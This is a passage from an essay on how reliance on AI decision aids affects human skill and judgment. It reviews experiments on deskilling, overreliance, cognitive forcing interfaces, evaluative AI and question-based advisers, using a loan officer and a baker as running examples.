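Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. The results don't rule out a modest loss, particularly as some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last period. But a loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely for experienced doctors, though the comparison is imperfect because the two studies counted different growths.

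Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the Polish doctors may have lost the habit of searching carefully but could have regained it. Training may matter as well. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own than those who hadn't, although the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

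Even a real loss of skill could be worth accepting. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic uses AI in a share *s* of examinations, gains 8.1 points in those and loses 6.0 in the rest, it comes out ahead when

8.1*s* > 6.0(1 − *s*), which means *s* is above about 43%.

The sum assumes that the Polish loss is as reported and that the trial gains carry over to ordinary clinics, which recent studies have questioned. If experienced doctors gain nothing from the AI, as in Norway, no amount of use would make up for a loss. Still, the sum shows why people can give up mental arithmetic without much regret, because a calculator is nearly always available.

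Randomised experiments give clearer evidence about people who are still learning. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, involved nearly a thousand high-school students. Students who had practised maths with GPT-4 did 17% worse without it than students who had never had it. A tutoring version with safeguards largely avoided the harm.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. According to Anthropic, those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The study had only 52 participants. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that the lowest scores came from developers who had delegated the work to the AI.

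Larger experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested people on fractions. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for about a dozen problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, this group solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone from the start. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and the AI could have helped weaker participants solve enough to avoid exclusion. The second experiment screened people with a test beforehand instead, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

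Within the AI group, people who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. People in the AI group chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a 2026 study of logic puzzles, has the same weakness. Participants who had earlier asked for AI help solved 3.42 puzzles a minute unaided, while those who hadn't solved 3.86.

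The people with AI had missed some practice, though fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't have erased their knowledge of fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that these participants had also come to expect immediate answers. In the first experiment, they skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the others. Nobody's pay depended on the answers, so it was easy to give up. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) mentions an experiment by Karny and colleagues that found no later loss of skill, so the effect isn't universal.

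An often-cited study by Kosmyna and colleagues, which used EEG to record electrical activity in the brain, adds little to this evidence. Liu and colleagues list it among studies with small samples, and brain activity during a task doesn't measure skill. A person using a calculator presumably does less mental work than someone doing long division, but that doesn't show whether the calculator user could still do long division a week later.

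None of these studies tested whether people become worse at choosing criteria. They tested finding growths, solving fractions and correcting code, which all have right answers. The closest evidence for lenders is a study of financial professionals cited by Buijsman and colleagues. As these professionals relied more on AI, they reported knowing less about their customers and about how to do tasks unaided. These are self-reports, but an officer who knows less about customers has less information for judging whether a cut-off suits them.

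The second step of the argument for deference assumes that people can't tell when the system is wrong, and loss of skill may make that assumption true. The developers who learned with AI were weakest at finding errors. If a bank stops training its officers to judge loans, on the grounds that they can't improve on the software, the next generation of officers may be unable to tell when the software is wrong, even if the present one can.

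### When everyone uses the same system

A system can be a good choice for each user and still cause trouble when everyone chooses it. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a good applicant who tries all five has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being refused by all of them (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If all five use the same software with the same settings, the chance is 1 in 5. Each bank is as accurate as before, so none has a reason to notice the problem.

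Poor criteria are also harder to discover when every bank shares them. If some banks lend at an 18% risk and others don't, the lenders' records eventually show what happens to such borrowers and their shops. If every bank refuses them, there are no such records, and the cut-off could stay in place for decades, supported by data that is accurate but leaves out the people it excludes.

Chatbots could spread values in a similar way. Buijsman and colleagues cite research showing that ChatGPT tends to align with American norms and opinions. They argue that people from other backgrounds are especially likely to pick up values that don't fit their commitments. A baker in Lagos and one in Leeds might both ask a chatbot whether to borrow money for a second shop and get advice that treats family obligations as a distraction from cash flow. Each could find the advice helpful without knowing that the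 other had received it.

Uniformity has advantages, though. If two officers at the same bank give different answers to identical applicants, the bank is treating one of them unfairly, and software can prevent that. People also copied each other's standards before computers, through textbooks, professional training and fashion. And using one product doesn't always produce one answer, since Claude Code's methods varied more than those of teams of human analysts.

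However, each bank can treat its applicants consistently without using the same criteria as other banks. If two banks each choose their own cut-off and apply it to everyone, applicants get equal treatment within each bank, and someone rejected by one can still try the other. This variety disappears only if both banks keep the supplier's setting, so the concern about uniformity is greatest where nobody has examined the criteria. There is no value in variety on matters of fact, such as the bakery's takings.

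### People who had no adviser before

These arguments mostly compare a person who defers with one who deliberates well, but many people wouldn't deliberate well on their own. The baker may have no accountant and may be planning the second shop on a brother-in-law's advice. A chatbot that asks about rent and seasonal trade would probably improve the decision, even if it supplied most of the criteria. Both large reviews found a gain over people working alone, which is evidence that such help is worth having. People who can afford to have a professional check their decisions may also find it easier to tell others to think for themselves.

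This is a good reason to let the baker use a chatbot, and to worry less about displacement when the alternative is a hurried guess. But the chatbot can provide the missing knowledge without choosing the baker's priorities. It could explain what a default would mean for the first shop and leave the baker to judge how bad that would be.

AI can also make it easier to compare frameworks, as spreadsheets made it easier to compare scenarios. An officer can have the same application assessed under three cut-offs, or with the baker's losses included, and see the results in a minute. This might once have taken an afternoon, and few officers would have bothered. Deferring to the system would then free time for the part of the decision that most needs a person. Whether officers use the time that way depends a good deal on their workload, since a bank may give them more files.

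Philosophers have had a similar disagreement about practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a situation calls for. Eisikovits and Feldman argue that people develop it by making everyday judgments, so they will lose it if AI makes those judgments for them. Yang replies that artificial advisers might train it instead. The experiments on learning suggest that both could be right about different advisers, since the ordinary chatbot left students worse at maths while the tutoring version largely avoided the harm. Unlike a maths tutor, though, a tutor in practical wisdom would have no answer key for the officer's decision about the baker, so it would have to ask for the officer's reasons and find the best case against them.

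## Interfaces that make people think before accepting an answer

An officer who has to give reasons to a tutor is at least thinking about the decision. Most designers have tried something simpler. They keep the software's verdict but change what happens before a person accepts it. The software can explain the verdict, hold it back until the officer has decided, make the officer wait, or show a criticism of it. Researchers have mostly tested these designs on questions with right answers.

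### Why explanations often fail to help

Explanations are meant to help people catch a system's mistakes. If the software shows that it marked the baker down for low takings, the loan officer can check the bank statement and reject the verdict if the figure is wrong. Early experiments didn't establish that this works. People who saw explanations did better than people working alone, but as *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out, the AI in those experiments was more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores, whether or not they had understood the explanation.

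Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw a recommendation and the AI's confidence in it. Some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this consisted of highlighted phrases that supported the AI's answer.

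On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure got 89%, and those who also saw an explanation got 88%. Explanations didn't significantly change overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, which helped when it was right and usually hurt when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there and learned to trust it less.

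Highlighting the evidence for an AI's answer can lead people to accept a wrong one. Suppose a review opens with praise and ends in disappointment, and the AI wrongly calls it positive. The AI highlights the praise, and a reader in a hurry may stop there. Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final answers were no more accurate.

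Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence rather than evaluating the content of each one. A loan officer who reads "strong cash flow, eleven years of trading" under every approval may come to feel that the software is competent without checking either claim.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

People may skip an AI's explanation because reading it saves them little effort, rather than because they are lazy. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that following the explanation of a reading-comprehension answer takes about as much effort as reading the passage. People therefore lose little by skipping such an explanation. If the task were hard and the explanation quick to check, checking would be sensible,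 as it is for an officer whose software makes enough mistakes to justify spending five minutes checking each file.

They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. In some versions it also drew a route to the exit it named, and whenever it was wrong, the route went through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, the drawn route did not detectably change how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance. A written list of turns contained the same information but took effort to follow, and it did no better than showing the answer alone. In a small exploratory version, the route turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. Paying people 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct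 maze also reduced overreliance.

The drawn routes seem to have done this without making people reject good advice, since overall accuracy on the large mazes went up. But the researchers had made sure that every wrong answer left a visible mark. A bank's software could similarly show the line of the statement it had read for the bakery's takings, so that the officer could spot £12,000 misread as £120,000. The officer couldn't check an 18% chance of default this way, because that figure doesn't come from a single line of the statement.

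Tests with language models fit this account. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a preregistered experiment, people answered two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources, and inconsistencies within a wrong explanation, were associated with less overreliance. An inconsistency gives readers a visible sign that something is wrong. Models that write better produce fewer inconsistencies, so as models improve, their remaining mistakes may become harder to catch this way.

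### Decide first, wait or ask

Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt a quick judgment. A cognitive forcing function does this in software. It is an interface feature that makes a person think before seeing or accepting the system's advice. Buçinca and colleagues built three:

- Decide first. The person gives an answer, then sees the AI's suggestion with its explanation and can change the answer.
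- Wait. The screen says that the AI is processing the image, and the suggestion appears after 30 seconds.
- Ask. The suggestion stays hidden until the person clicks a button to see it.

They tested these on 199 people recruited online, alongside designs that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately or offered no AI at all. People looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each, and replaced it with something low in carbohydrate that tasted similar. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Each person tried two designs and answered 13 questions with each, three of which came with wrong advice.

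| Picking the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right, over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs made people follow fewer wrong suggestions and more than tripled their right answers when the AI was wrong. People with no AI still did far better on the same meals. On a stricter measure, which also required people to choose the best replacement, the forcing designs raised right answers only from 3% to 9% when the AI was wrong. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first works better than waiting.

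People rated the forcing designs as more complex. On average they also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those two differences could be due to chance. The link between ratings and performance was clearer. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A software company that chose the interface users preferred would therefore tend to end up with more errors in those cases.

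Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether forcing helped everyone equally. They split people by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thought. Among those who enjoy it more, forcing reduced how often they followed wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. Among the others, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. They concluded that forcing mainly helps people who already do well, and might widen the gap between the two groups.

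That conclusion is plausible but uncertain, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other does not show that the groups differ. Both groups also improved by a similar amount at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29%, and from 9% to 26%). People who enjoy thinking gained most, yet they liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones, while the others rated both about the same.

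The ask design, which makes people request the AI's answer, is probably the easiest to get round. In film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people requested the answer on about five questions out of six. When people ask that often, the extra click may add little thought.

### Experts who decide first

Professionals might gain more than members of the public from deciding first, because their first answers are better. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings changed 70 of their 10,560 answers afterwards. Even where the AI disagreed with them, they revised only about 5%.

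The red triangle appeared when the AI's confidence in a finding reached 60%. Radiologists who saw it from the start reported 20% of the findings just below that level and 48% of those just above it. Those who decided first reported 25% and 40%. This second group hardly changed any answers, so its 15-point gap must come mostly from the X-rays themselves. The triangle probably accounts for the other 13 points of the first group's 28-point gap.

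Deciding first therefore kept the triangle from swaying the radiologists' judgment, but it also nearly wasted the AI's analysis. Holmberg and colleagues point out that even this design keeps the software's analysis separate from the person's. A loan officer who has written "refuse" may read the software's approval mainly as something to argue against.

### A chatbot that unlocks

Writing has no single right answer, and people can ask a chatbot for a finished text before they have a view of their own. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) applied a version of deciding first to writing. They asked 398 people to write a short essay on the four-day working week. One group had an ordinary chatbot throughout, and another had none. A third group started with a tutoring chatbot and got the ordinary one, which would write text for them, only once their draft contained a position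 and at least one argument for it. A fourth group got the ordinary chatbot after the same delays, whatever they had written.

| | Ordinary chatbot | Unlocked by the writer's own argument | Unlocked by the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to the chatbot | 3.35 | 7.70 | 5.40 |
| Share of the essay copied word for word from the chatbot | 47% | 27% | 25% |

People who had to unlock the chatbot with an argument spent longer on the essay than those given the ordinary chatbot, and said it took more effort. Afterwards, everyone checked eight AI-written passages for errors without help. The unlocking group finished this task faster, so total time did not differ significantly. Fewer than half of those who unlocked the ordinary chatbot used it.

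The results suggest that the lock has few drawbacks, but they don't show that it caused the drop in copying. The clock group copied just as little, even though many of its members got the ordinary chatbot before they had written an argument, 16 of them while the page was still blank. The tutoring chatbot, which the first group never had, may have caused the drop instead. Su and colleagues also recruited the clock group later, and 34 of its 94 members finished without the ordinary chatbot unlocking, 14 of them because of a software fault.

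Delaying a system's answer can also do harm. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to a language model helped critical thinking when time was short but could impair it when people had plenty of time. A loan officer with a long queue might therefore do worse if made to wait for the answer.

### Partial explanations, questions and critiques

Another approach is to give a partial explanation, which leaves out some of the AI's reasoning so that the reader has to reconstruct it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, report that such explanations have reduced overreliance and, in some cases, helped people learn without making them less accurate at the time. They doubt that partial explanations suit long documents, where readers already have too much to work through. Readers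 of a credit memo might also not notice that a paragraph was missing.

Ghosh and colleagues tested questions instead. AI agents now often produce a plan before they start work, and a person who accepts the plan may also accept much of the framework behind it. The study showed 214 people an AI's plan and draft for a writing task, such as a summary of product reviews. Before judging the draft, some people answered questions about what the plan assumed, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

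The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and added no mental load, while asking both kinds seemed to work less well. This ranking is tentative because none of the three versions differed significantly from asking no questions. In separate interviews, people thought the what-if questions were more helpful, which is another sign that designers can't rely on users' preferences.

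Some interfaces show critiques that the user does not have to answer. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024) argues for AI as a "provocateur" that criticises a person's work and may ask whether it is worth doing. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues built this idea into a spreadsheet tool for drawing up shortlists, described in *It makes you think* (2025). The AI proposed criteria with suggested weights, and a box under each criterion gave a short criticism or an alternative. For example, if a criterion favoured detailed grant proposals, the criticism might be that a detailed proposal does not guarantee success.

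Each of the 24 participants shortlisted either charities for grants or bad films for a family evening, and half of them saw the critiques. Drosos and colleagues found signs, in interviews and in what participants said as they worked, that the critiques had made people question the suggestions. People who saw critiques also reflected aloud more often and made shortlists that resembled each other less, but neither difference was statistically significant. For the charities, the median similarity was 0.30 with critiques and 0.47 without, on a scale where 1 means identical. Questionnaires about reflection and trust showed no effect.

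The study had six people in each combination of task and version, so it could have missed a large effect. It is still one of the few tests where people could change the criteria and their weights, and where there was no correct shortlist. But the same AI wrote the criteria and the critiques, so the critiques were not independent.

### The cost in good advice

An interface that makes people sceptical can make them reject right answers as well as wrong ones. The meal experiment allows a rough estimate of the cost. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, so if *a* is the share people got right when it was right, then with the advice shown at once

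0.75*a* + 0.25 × 8% = 56%, which gives *a* = 72%.

The same sum for the forcing designs gives 67%. Forcing thus gained 19 points on questions where the AI was wrong and lost about 5 where it was right. If the AI is right on a share *q* of questions, forcing improves accuracy when

19(1 − *q*) > 5*q*, which means *q* is below about 79%.

These figures come from rounded averages, so the loss could be somewhat larger or smaller, but they explain why the forcing designs left overall accuracy unchanged. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same behaviour would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points. A bank might accept that loss if following wrong advice cost more than about five times as much as rejecting right advice.

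The radiologists' results show a similar pattern. On the findings where experts agree most, those who decided before seeing the AI's output were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw it immediately. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. These differences are small for a group of 19 people, but when an AI is usually right, the 2-point loss applies to many more cases than the 4-point gain.

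Newer experiments suggest that many interfaces change how often people follow advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. With one interface, they overrode 44% of its wrong answers and 32% of its right ones. With another, they overrode 35% and 23%, so the gap stayed at about 12 points. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, overriding it could improve decisions overall only if people were more than three times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. With both interfaces they were less than twice as likely, so the interface that made people follow the AI more produced better decisions.

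*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a test of three other designs on 400 people, who answered law-school logic questions or estimated quantities from images. One design showed a permanent warning not to rely on the AI, another highlighted uncertain words in the AI's answer, and the third implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions, but they generally did not help people rely on the AI at the right times. In some versions, people became more confident after relying on it badly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), an overview of such research, also reports mixed results. Several designs had no effect or a harmful one.

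### Time and repeated use

The time these designs take varies a good deal. The radiologists averaged about 190 seconds an image whether or not they decided first. A compulsory 30-second wait would take up 3 hours and 20 minutes of an officer's day if the officer had four hundred files to review. Explanations that are quick to check may save time, and a critique adds the time it takes to read two sentences.

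Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only on the small share of cases where it seems likely to improve the decision. If the software made the officer wait on one file in twenty, the delay would fall to 10 minutes a day. Choosing those files is difficult because the most obvious signal, the AI's own uncertainty, misses the mistakes the AI makes confidently. Bansal and colleagues suspect those were the mistakes people found hardest to spot.

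We don't know whether any of these effects last. The meal study took about 15 minutes and the essay study about an hour, and each person in the shortlisting study did one task in a single session. The radiologists reviewed 40 images in two sessions. None of these experiments followed people for weeks of ordinary work, so they can't show what happens once people get used to the interruption.

The effect may fade over time. An officer who must enter a provisional verdict can type "approve" on every file and then read what the software recommends. One who sees the same yellow box each morning may stop reading it. A bank could check for this by tracking how long officers take over their provisional verdicts and how accurate those verdicts are. If both fall over three months, the step has become a formality. But practice might also help, because an officer who forms a view of every file before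 seeing the score keeps using the skill needed to notice a bad score.

### Careful thought inside someone else's criteria

Suppose the bank adopts the decide-first design and it works perfectly. The officer reads the baker's accounts, estimates an 18% chance of default, compares it with the 15% cut-off in the bank's guidance and enters "refuse". The software then shows its verdict, which is also to refuse because it uses the same cut-off. The agreement looks like independent confirmation. A 30-second wait would give the officer time to recheck the takings, and a button could hide the advice until the officer asked for it, but the 15% cut-off would remain in the guidance either way.

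*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes a related criticism of cognitive forcing. These designs are still built around a recommendation, because they explain only the machine's choice and give no useful information about the other options. The officer who thinks hard about whether to accept a recommended refusal learns nothing about how a £25,000 loan would turn out.

The meal experiment had its own hidden criterion. Buçinca and colleagues ranked the replacements by combining the cut in carbohydrate, *c*, with the similarity in flavour, *f*, using the formula 2*cf* / (*c* + *f*), which gives them equal weight. Suppose one replacement cuts carbohydrate by 80% but is only 20% similar in flavour, while another cuts it by 50% and is 40% similar. They score 0.32 and 0.44, so the second counts as the better answer. Someone cooking for a relative with diabetes might reasonably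 choose the first, but the experiment would record that choice as a mistake.

Waiting or deciding first would not have brought that formula to anyone's attention, because those designs directed people's effort at the answer. The questions about a plan's assumptions and the critiques of shortlisting criteria come closer, since they direct some of that effort at the framework. The other designs could make an unexamined cut-off harder to notice. An officer who has just caught the software misreading the baker's takings has good reason to feel in charge of the decision, and may be less inclined to ask where the 15% came from.

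## Interfaces that leave the criteria with the person

An officer is likely to question the 15% cut-off only if shown that another figure was possible and what it would change. Some designs come closer to showing this than a delay or an explanation does. They leave out the recommendation, have the person set weights before seeing the system's, or give feedback on reasons the person has already written down.

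### Evidence for and against, with no recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* An evaluative system gives evidence for and against several options without recommending one. Miller compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice, while Prudence asks what you have in mind and tells you what counts for and against it. Three people in an audience of more than a hundred preferred Bluster. People might choose differently at work, since Prudence leaves them with more to do.

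His main example is diagnosing a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The software sets aside the unlikely ones, leaving three. The doctor picks one, say basal cell carcinoma, and sees that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. The doctor can then examine another condition or compare two. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists that supports working this way. Trainees who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it.

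A loan officer could use such a tool to ask about a £25,000 loan. But the software still filters the options and, as Holmberg and colleagues point out, produces the evidence without involving the person. If "owns property" is listed as a point in favour, somebody has already decided that property matters. According to Miller's own scorecard, evaluative AI also doesn't help people work out how much each outcome matters to those affected, and the cut-off depends on that judgement.

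Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran the first controlled test. They asked 302 people whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about half the houses. Its evidence took the form of a weight for each fact about a house:

weight = log [chance of the fact if the price is high / chance of the fact if it is not]

If 60% of high-priced houses have a fireplace and 20% of other houses do, the ratio is 3 and the weight is positive, so a fireplace supports "high". A ratio below 1 gives a negative weight.

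| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's prediction and the evidence about it | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence about all three prices, with no prediction | 53% | 24% |

People who saw evidence about all three prices also estimated their chances of being right slightly more accurately, and took no longer. Compared with people using the ordinary design, they agreed with wrong predictions about 21 percentage points less often and with right ones about 7 points less often. By the same calculation as for the forcing designs, the change can improve accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 75% of the time. The real threshold is probably lower, because someone who rejects a wrong price may choose another wrong one.

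The evidence could also mislead. For one house, all of it favoured "medium" and counted strongly against "high". Everyone who saw this evidence chose "medium", but the right answer was "high".

Le and colleagues also suggest letting an expert change the weights by multiplying each one by a number for its importance. Dense hair on a skin image, for example, might affect the model's output but has nothing to do with cancer, so a doctor could set its number to zero. The experiment didn't include this feature.

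A later test was less encouraging. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median, based on 20 characteristics. In the evaluative version, people clicked one button for evidence in favour and another for evidence against. Performance did not differ significantly between this version, three other kinds of AI help and no help. The evaluative group had the worst average score, 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people without AI. Lower scores are better on this measure, and always answering "50%" scores 0.25.

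Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group opened the evidence in every round. When they explained their decisions, they mentioned 1.6 of the characteristics on average, compared with 3.1 for people working alone. People using the AI's evidence may have had less reason to list characteristics, so this doesn't prove they considered fewer. But it suggests that a ready-made list of pros and cons can replace a person's own.

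Both experiments used members of the public, but Miller intended evaluative AI for accountable decision-makers with time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) similarly recommends it for experts in fields such as medicine and law, where the extra effort may be worthwhile. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working version for skin-cancer images, but according to Kornowicz, nobody had yet tested it on users.

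### Comparing weights with the system

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, asked people for their weights directly. Their participants predicted whether a US university would admit an applicant to a graduate programme. The process had four steps:

1. The person moved a slider for each attribute, such as grades or recommendation letters, to show how much it raised or lowered the applicant's chances. The sliders added up to an overall prediction.
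2. The AI's weights appeared beside the person's.
3. A chatbot pointed out large differences and invited the person to defend their view or question the AI's.
4. Either side could change its weights, and the overall prediction changed at once.

The AI's new weight for an attribute was an average of its old weight and the person's. The person's weight counted for more when the AI was uncertain or a language model rated the person's argument as strong. If *U* is the AI's uncertainty and *S* is the argument's rated strength, both between 0 and 1, the AI's old weight gets a share of (1 − *U*) / (1 − *U* + *S*), and the person's gets the rest. Suppose the AI's weight adds 13 points for an applicant's grades and the person's subtracts 5. If *U* is 0.4 and *S* is 0.6, each weight gets a half share, so the AI's new weight adds 4 points.

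Of the 153 participants, 48 used this system, 51 used an ordinary AI and 54 worked alone. All had once been admitted to a US graduate programme. Ma and colleagues chose four difficult cases, on which the AI was right about half the time.

| | Ordinary AI | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 52% | 60% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 65% | 47% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 29% | 32% |
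| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

The difference in how often people rejected correct advice could easily be due to chance. Neither AI group differed significantly in accuracy from people working alone. The ordinary AI group also made a prediction before seeing the AI's, so the benefit went beyond that of deciding first. But the deliberating group took seven times as long, and the experiment can't show whether the sliders, the conversation or just the extra time helped.

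The most relevant result for criteria concerns nationality, for which the AI added 11 points if an applicant was from the US and subtracted 4 if they were from Asia. Fifteen of the 48 people in the deliberating group identified biases in the AI's views, and one asked why an applicant's country should matter at all. This is good evidence that people can object to a criterion when they can see its weight and have a place to respond. However, most of the group apparently raised no such objection.

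The design still settled part of the framework, because people could weigh only the attributes on the list. Ma and colleagues also judged decisions against labels in a synthetic dataset, so someone who deliberately gave more weight to recommendation letters than the labels did could score lower. The formula for updating the AI's weights favors a well-argued case, but an articulate officer can argue well for a poor criterion. Thirteen participants were unsure why or how the AI's assessment had changed.

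### Building on the person's own reasons

Sliders suit criteria that have already been listed. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, let people explain their reasons in their own words. Their 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, managed an imaginary portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old, choosing among 31 stock funds. Each participant used two assistants, in random order. One recommended funds to buy or sell, and the other asked for a written plan and returned it with comments in bold. For example, someone who planned to buy only one of two biotechnology funds learned that the funds had different focuses, so holding both would spread the risk.

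| | Recommending | Extending the person's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds examined | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Confident before seeing the result | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Said it gave new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Preferred it overall | 11 people | 10 people |

With the recommending assistant, 45% of trades came directly from its suggestions. With the extending assistant, 23% of trades departed from the person's original plan. Portfolios became slightly more diverse by country with the extending assistant and by industry with the recommending one. The researchers reported no significance tests, so these figures are only an indication of what a larger study might find.

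In the interviews, people whose plans were unfinished said the comments helped, while those who had worked everything out tended to dismiss them. One admitted to "looking for sentences confirming my strategy". A bank using this design should therefore ask officers for their rough reasons early, before they become attached to a finished case.

Reicherts and colleagues also built both assistants to consider diversification and long-term prospects, but not recent news. Participants who were trying to profit from the news found the comments too general and ignored them. The participants' reasoning and the assistants' advice may both have been sound, but they relied on different criteria, and the comments on their plans didn't make that clear. A statement such as "This advice assumes you'll hold the funds for ten years" might have helped more.

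### Questions in place of advice

A system can also leave the reasoning to the person by asking questions. In 2023, Danry and colleagues proposed phrasing an AI's explanation as a question, which Ma and colleagues say is meant to help people think critically and spot flawed statements. The software might ask a loan officer, "If the baker missed that payment because of a flood, what can you infer about next year?" instead of stating that a missed payment makes default more likely. Ma and colleagues say the approach has had positive results, though such methods can make people rely too little on the AI. It is also easier to score whether someone spots a flawed statement than whether they choose a good criterion.

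Holmberg and colleagues describe a related idea, the "Reflection Machine", which bases its questions on both the data and the person's own analysis. If an officer had written only about cash flow, it could ask why the analysis left out security.

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) makes a broader case for questions. He contrasts them with nudges, which steer people by changing how options appear without removing any. Suppose a hurried customer on a food-delivery app would order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would choose the same on reflection. A banner advertising the area's most popular dishes makes the customer worry about missing out, so they order something else. Every option is still available, but the banner has introduced a criterion that the customer would reject on reflection.

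Koralus would rather have AI agents act like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student has considered the important questions but doesn't argue for a particular answer. The aim is a judgment that those questions would not change, which Koralus calls "erotetic equilibrium". A changed view is still the student's own, even if someone else asked the question that changed it.

Nobody can consider every question, so communities would build shared lists of the ones worth asking. For small-business loans, both borrowers and banks could contribute. Koralus also wants users to control their own agents and choose among competing ones. He offers no experiment showing that these proposals work.

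Questions can bias a decision too. "What would a default do to the baker?" favours refusal unless the officer also considers what refusal would do to the baker. Koralus accepts this, noting that someone using questions to manipulate can look like someone using them to find the truth. A bank could check for this bias by comparing the decisions of officers given different sets of questions.

### When to interrupt an agent

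Making an agent ask permission before every action is the simplest safeguard, but it can still leave the choice of criteria to the agent. Suppose an agent spends an afternoon on a credit memo and takes 40 actions, such as opening a file or running a forecast. If the officer spends 15 seconds approving each one, the approvals take ten minutes, and every request may be reasonable. But before its first request, the agent may have decided to judge the bakery on last year's cash flow without asking the officer.

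The officer could spend the same ten minutes on two checkpoints. At the start, the agent would set out the question, the options, the criteria and what would make it stop searching. Before writing the memo, it would report anything it had found that might change any of these. The second checkpoint matters because the officer may not know at the start that the bakery earns very little in August. The agent would still need permission for actions that are hard to undo, such as releasing money. Ghosh's experiment with questions about an AI's plan offers some support for checkpoints, but it didn't compare them with approving every action.

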